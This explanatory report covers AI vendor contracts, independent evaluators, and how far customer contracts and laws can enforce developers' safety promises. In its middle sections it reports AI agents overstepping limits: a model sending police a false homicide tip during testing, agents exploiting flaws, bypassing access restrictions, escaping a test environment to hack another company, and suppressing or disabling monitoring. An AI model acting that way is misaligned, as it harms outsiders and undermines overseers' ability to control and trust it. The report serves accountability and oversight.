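The old version made 18 errors and the new one 30. Only the 28 questions that one version got right and the other got wrong help compare them, and the new version got 20 of those wrong. If the two were equally accurate, the new version would get about half of the 28 wrong, and it would get 20 or more wrong by chance less than 2% of the time. The insurer therefore has good reason to reject the new version. If the 18 and 30 errors had come from two separate samples, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

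One weakness of replaying old questions is that policyholders' follow-up questions depend on the answers they get. The insurer should therefore also give the new version a small share of the traffic during the overlap and check some live conversations.

### Who checks the results

Each possible checker has different information and different interests.

| Checker | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable task |
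|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | can see the instructions, settings and all the logs | benefits from finding few errors | daily tests and early reports of faults |
| Insurer | knows its policies and receives the complaints | benefits from finding many errors, and cannot see the developer's systems | drawing the sample and organising the grading |
| Outside assessor | gains nothing directly from a high or low error rate | costs money and depends on others for access | a yearly check of the grading and records |

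Model developers have recently given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

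A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Companies had more control over publication in an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

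The insurer's contract can copy these assessors' terms on access and publication, even though they study the risks of powerful models, not answers about home insurance. An assessor should be able to report to both parties without the vendor's approval. The vendor could redact trade secrets, but not the number of errors, the model version or the dates of changes. Because the payment may depend on the report, the contract should limit any delay to, say, ten working days.

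Payment can threaten an assessor's independence. The insurer and the vendor should choose the assessor together, split the fee equally and agree that neither can dismiss the assessor because of a result.

Giving another organisation access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An assessor that held copies of policyholders' conversations would attract attackers, so it should read the conversations on the insurer's own systems.

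### Settling disputes about the count

The parties will still disagree about some answers, and a few disputed answers can decide a large payment. If reviewers find 31 errors in the sample, the vendor owes $22,000. If it successfully disputes two of them, it owes $18,000. If it successfully disputes three, the count falls to 28, below the breach threshold, and the vendor owes nothing.

Expert determination is a quick way to settle such disputes. The parties agree in the contract to accept an independent specialist's decision on a technical question, and the specialist usually works from documents without a hearing. English courts will normally uphold the decision even if it is mistaken, as long as the expert answered the question specified in the contract and there was no fraud.

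The contract therefore has to state the question carefully. An insurance specialist can decide whether an answer contains a Material Error under clause 4, and a software specialist can decide which model produced it. The contract should leave it to a court to decide whether the $40 per error is a penalty, because that is a legal question.

Both sides need the right to challenge the reviewers' decisions, to avoid the one-sided corrections that favoured Serco. Within ten working days, the vendor could dispute answers that reviewers marked as errors, and the insurer could dispute answers that reviewers passed. The expert would then have 15 working days to decide, while the disputed money stayed in escrow.

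Suppose the vendor disputes 5 of the 31 errors and the insurer submits 3 answers that reviewers passed. The expert removes two errors and adds one, so the final count is 30 and the vendor owes $20,000. If the parties have agreed to divide the expert's fee according to how many of the eight answers each lost, they pay half each, because each lost four.

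## Deciding whether customer contracts can carry safety promises to the public

The insurer's contract protects the insurer from wrong answers. The companies that develop the most powerful AI models also make promises to the public about much larger risks. They promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to add safeguards before release, and to report what they find. Many publish these promises in a safety framework, a document that sets out the tests and how the company will respond to bad results.

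A safety promise to the public is enforceable through a customer contract only if somebody has both the right to sue and a reason to do so. The parties must also be able to estimate the loss, people outside the company must be able to see the breach, and the developer must be able to pay. A promise to publish a test report can meet these conditions, but a promise that a model will never cause a disaster usually can't.

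### How well developers have kept voluntary promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure only public disclosure, so a company that protects its weights without saying so would also score zero.

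In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. According to press reports in 2024, the team never received that much. Stating a specific share made the promise easier to check, but nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it.

Companies that joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme promised to reduce pollution but faced no sanctions for failing. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported no evidence that joining had made companies improve faster, and members may have improved more slowly than other firms.

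### Harm to people outside the contract

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test in which it carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

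Anthropic told the police about Claude's false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, so no detective spent time on it. The police still called the delay unacceptable.

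Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases. Models also used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

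Other tests in 2026 had more serious effects. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

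The insurer's SLA would not have covered any of these events, even if the insurer had been using the same models, because it covers how the assistant behaves with policyholders and these events happened in tests. A contract meant to protect the public would have to cover what the developer does with a model before and outside any sale.

### Who has the right to sue

A published safety framework is not usually a contract, because the developer addresses it to nobody in particular and receives nothing in return. A customer can write the same promise into its contract with the developer and sue if the developer breaks it, but the people the promise protects normally cannot sue, under a rule called privity.

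The rule has exceptions. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, so a term about "policyholders" could qualify. US courts similarly let intended beneficiaries sue, but not people who would benefit only incidentally.

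Members of the public often fall into the second group. In 1928 New York's highest court heard a case against a water company that had promised the city of Rensselaer to supply its fire hydrants. The company failed to supply enough water during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. The warehouse's owner lost because the company had made its promise to the city, and the court did not think the company had agreed to be liable to every resident.

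Vendors usually exclude outsiders' rights in a standard clause. They have good reasons:

- They cannot predict how many people might claim, or for how much.
- They might have to pay twice for one error, once to the customer and once to the person who relied on it.
- Under the English Act, they may need an outsider's consent to change a term on which that person has relied.

A customer could answer most of these objections by giving the right to one named body, such as a consumer organisation, and setting a limit on its claims.

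Without such a term, enforcement depends on the customer, which can normally recover only its own loss. But a court can sometimes order a party to keep a promise that benefits an outsider. In Beswick v Beswick, a coal merchant sold his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after the merchant died. The nephew made one payment and stopped. The widow could not sue in her own right, but she could sue as administrator of her husband's estate, and in 1967 the House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay her.

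The insurer could ask for a similar order if a developer failed to publish a promised safety report. But it would have little reason to pay for the lawsuit if the missing report did not affect its policyholders. A government that buys AI has more reason to sue, because protecting the public is part of its job.

### Losses too large to estimate or pay

The insurer based its $40 per wrong answer on calls, complaints and compensation, but nobody has comparable records for an AI disaster. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A billion dollars is about 833 years of the insurer's fees. By the rule of three, even thousands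 of clean tests would be weak evidence of how likely such an event is.

The insurer would also struggle to justify a claim for $1 billion if strangers had suffered the harm. A court would probably refuse to enforce that sum because it would see it as a penalty. It would be more likely to enforce $100,000, but a large developer would hardly notice losing that amount.

Even an enforceable billion-dollar payment may not give the developer enough reason to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $600,000 a year would remove the risk.

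| | Average yearly cost of the risk | Is the $600,000 precaution worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million | yes |
| A developer with $4 billion of assets | $4 billion ÷ 10,000 = $400,000 | no |

The developer cannot lose more than it has, so raising the agreed sum to $20 billion would not increase what it stands to lose. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Insurance or a bond helps only up to its limit.

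Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would award extra damages for the larger risk, while the developer could still afford to pay them. The Hugging Face hack might qualify. Weil's proposal concerns tort law, which lets injured people sue without a contract. It would be hard to copy in a customer contract because the agreed sum has to be in proportion to the customer's own interest.

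### Whether people outside the company would see the breach

A missing report is obvious, but a forbidden action during an internal test may appear only in the developer's own logs, where even the developer can overlook it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. While gathering material to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case, from January.

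Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as severe. The fourth case was found partly because an outside evaluator was due to see the records, which is a good reason to give evaluators access.

Logs are less useful if agents can interfere with them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. METR's earlier collection of incidents contained no case of an agent effectively disabling monitoring. A promise to keep logs should therefore require the developer to store them where its agents cannot change them.

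A badly designed payment could make breaches harder to find. If a developer owed money for every incident it discovered, it would save money by searching less. The contract should require regular searches and charge less for incidents that the developer finds and reports itself.

### A process term with a payment

A fixed sum works much better for promises to run a test, publish a report, give notice or keep logs than for promises about severe outcomes.

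| Condition | No catastrophic incident | Test report before release | Notice of an incident within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can sue | the customer, but most victims cannot | any customer with the term | any customer with the term |
| Loss can be estimated | no | yes, from the cost of the customer's own checks | yes, from the cost of checking past work |
| Breach can be seen | usually, though its cause may be unclear | yes | only with access to logs |
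| Developer can pay | perhaps not | yes | yes |

The customer can often check a publication date without special access. For example, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone can see if one is late. It is harder to judge whether a report is honest and thorough. A developer could run a weak test and publish the result on time, so the contract has to specify the tests as well as the deadline.

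The invented terms below continue the insurer's contract. They are written for a vendor that also developed the model. A vendor that uses another developer's model needs matching promises from that developer.

17. Safety process. The Vendor will:
    - (a) run the tests in Schedule C on each new model version and give the Insurer the full results at least ten working days before using it for policyholders
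    - (b) search its logs every week for actions by any model version the Insurer uses that broke the Vendor's rules and affected people outside the Vendor, including actions during internal tests
    - (c) report each such action to the Insurer and to those affected within 72 hours of the time when the logs first show it
    - (d) keep the logs for two years where the model cannot alter them.
18. Payment. The Vendor pays $1,000 for each day that it is late with a report under 17(a) or 17(c), up to 60 days for each report. It pays half if its own search found the action.
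19. Continuing duty. Payment does not release the Vendor from the duty. The Insurer may ask a court to order the Vendor to perform it, and may end the contract if the Vendor is more than 30 days late.

The $1,000 is an estimate of the insurer's own cost. Each day the insurer used the assistant without the information, its staff would check an extra 300 answers. At five minutes each, this would take 25 hours and cost $1,000 at $40 an hour.

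Under these terms, a vendor in Anthropic's position would have had to report the false tip by 21 July. A report on 7 October would be 78 days late, so the vendor would owe $30,000, which is half the $60,000 maximum because it found the case itself. If 1,000 customers had the same terms, it would owe $30 million in total. A court might doubt that a spam message to a police website required each customer to check 18,000 answers, so the parties could set a lower rate for incidents unrelated to the customer's service.

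### How a payment can become permission

The usual objection to attaching a financial penalty to a safety promise is that the developer may treat the penalty as the price of ignoring the promise. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a well-known example in 2000. After six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

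The fine in the study was small and applied to parents. A larger payment might have worked, and software companies may respond differently. But the study shows that a weak penalty can be worse than none, because it may replace a sense of obligation. Term 19 reduces this risk by keeping the duty in force after the vendor pays.

### Proposals to bind developers

A developer can make a public promise enforceable without signing a contract with each person. In 1891 a company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the ball, fell ill and sued. In 1892 the Court of Appeal held that the advertisement was an offer, which she had accepted by using the product. A developer could similarly offer a reward to the first person who proved that it had released a model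 without a promised test, though outsiders would find it difficult to get the proof.

In 1990, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a stronger commitment for environmental risks. Before starting a risky project, a company would deposit a bond equal to the best estimate of the worst damage the project could cause. It would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would not happen. They argued that the company would have to deal with the uncertainty itself and would gain from research that proved its project safe.

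Jason Shogren and colleagues replied in 1993 that many firms could not spare so much cash and that whoever held the bond might be tempted to keep it unfairly. Both problems would be severe for AI. If a developer could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere and the bond paid 3%, a $1 billion bond would cost it $70 million a year. A large company might be able to afford this, but a small one could not, even if its models were safer.

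In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another kind of binding promise, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would agree in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise would cost little while such profits were remote, and a contract would be harder to abandon than a pledge. However, a company might still try to move the profits to a business that had not signed. A safety promise would have the same weakness if a developer could move its riskiest work to another company.

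A company can also make safety promises to a public official. In October 2025, while changing its corporate structure, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's Attorney General. OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The Attorney General can complain if OpenAI breaks this promise, but it is difficult to prove what directors had in mind.

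### Fines and lawsuits by public authorities

Public authorities do not need a customer's contract to act. The main routes differ greatly in the amounts at stake.

| Route | Who can seek the money | Maximum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
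| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General and some other public lawyers | $2,500 per violation in civil penalties, plus court orders | case against OpenAI pending |

SB 53 comes closest to enforcing developers' published promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Developers can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain why, so a customer can get firmer protection by attaching the current version to its contract.

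The penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the size at which these duties apply. An analysis for the California Assembly records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. If skipping a test earned a developer an extra $50 million through an earlier launch, a $1 million fine would not deter it. An EU fine of 3% on a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, enough to deter a developer that expects to be caught. With only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine falls to $30 million, which is less than the $50 million gained by skipping the test.

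New York has started to prepare for enforcement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers have until 1 January to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November.

The day before, California had tested another approach by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state alleges a public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law. The state claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone, the Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits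 from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

A deception claim can succeed without a contract because it depends on what the company told the public. But the risk of such claims gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, as does SB 53's penalty for developers that break their own safety frameworks. Laws that require particular tests or reports are therefore a useful backstop.

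These laws still leave gaps that a contract can fill. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. New York allows 72 hours. But many of the incidents the two laws cover involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not count. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny. A customer that wants to hear about smaller incidents, or to read the reports, needs a term like 17(c).
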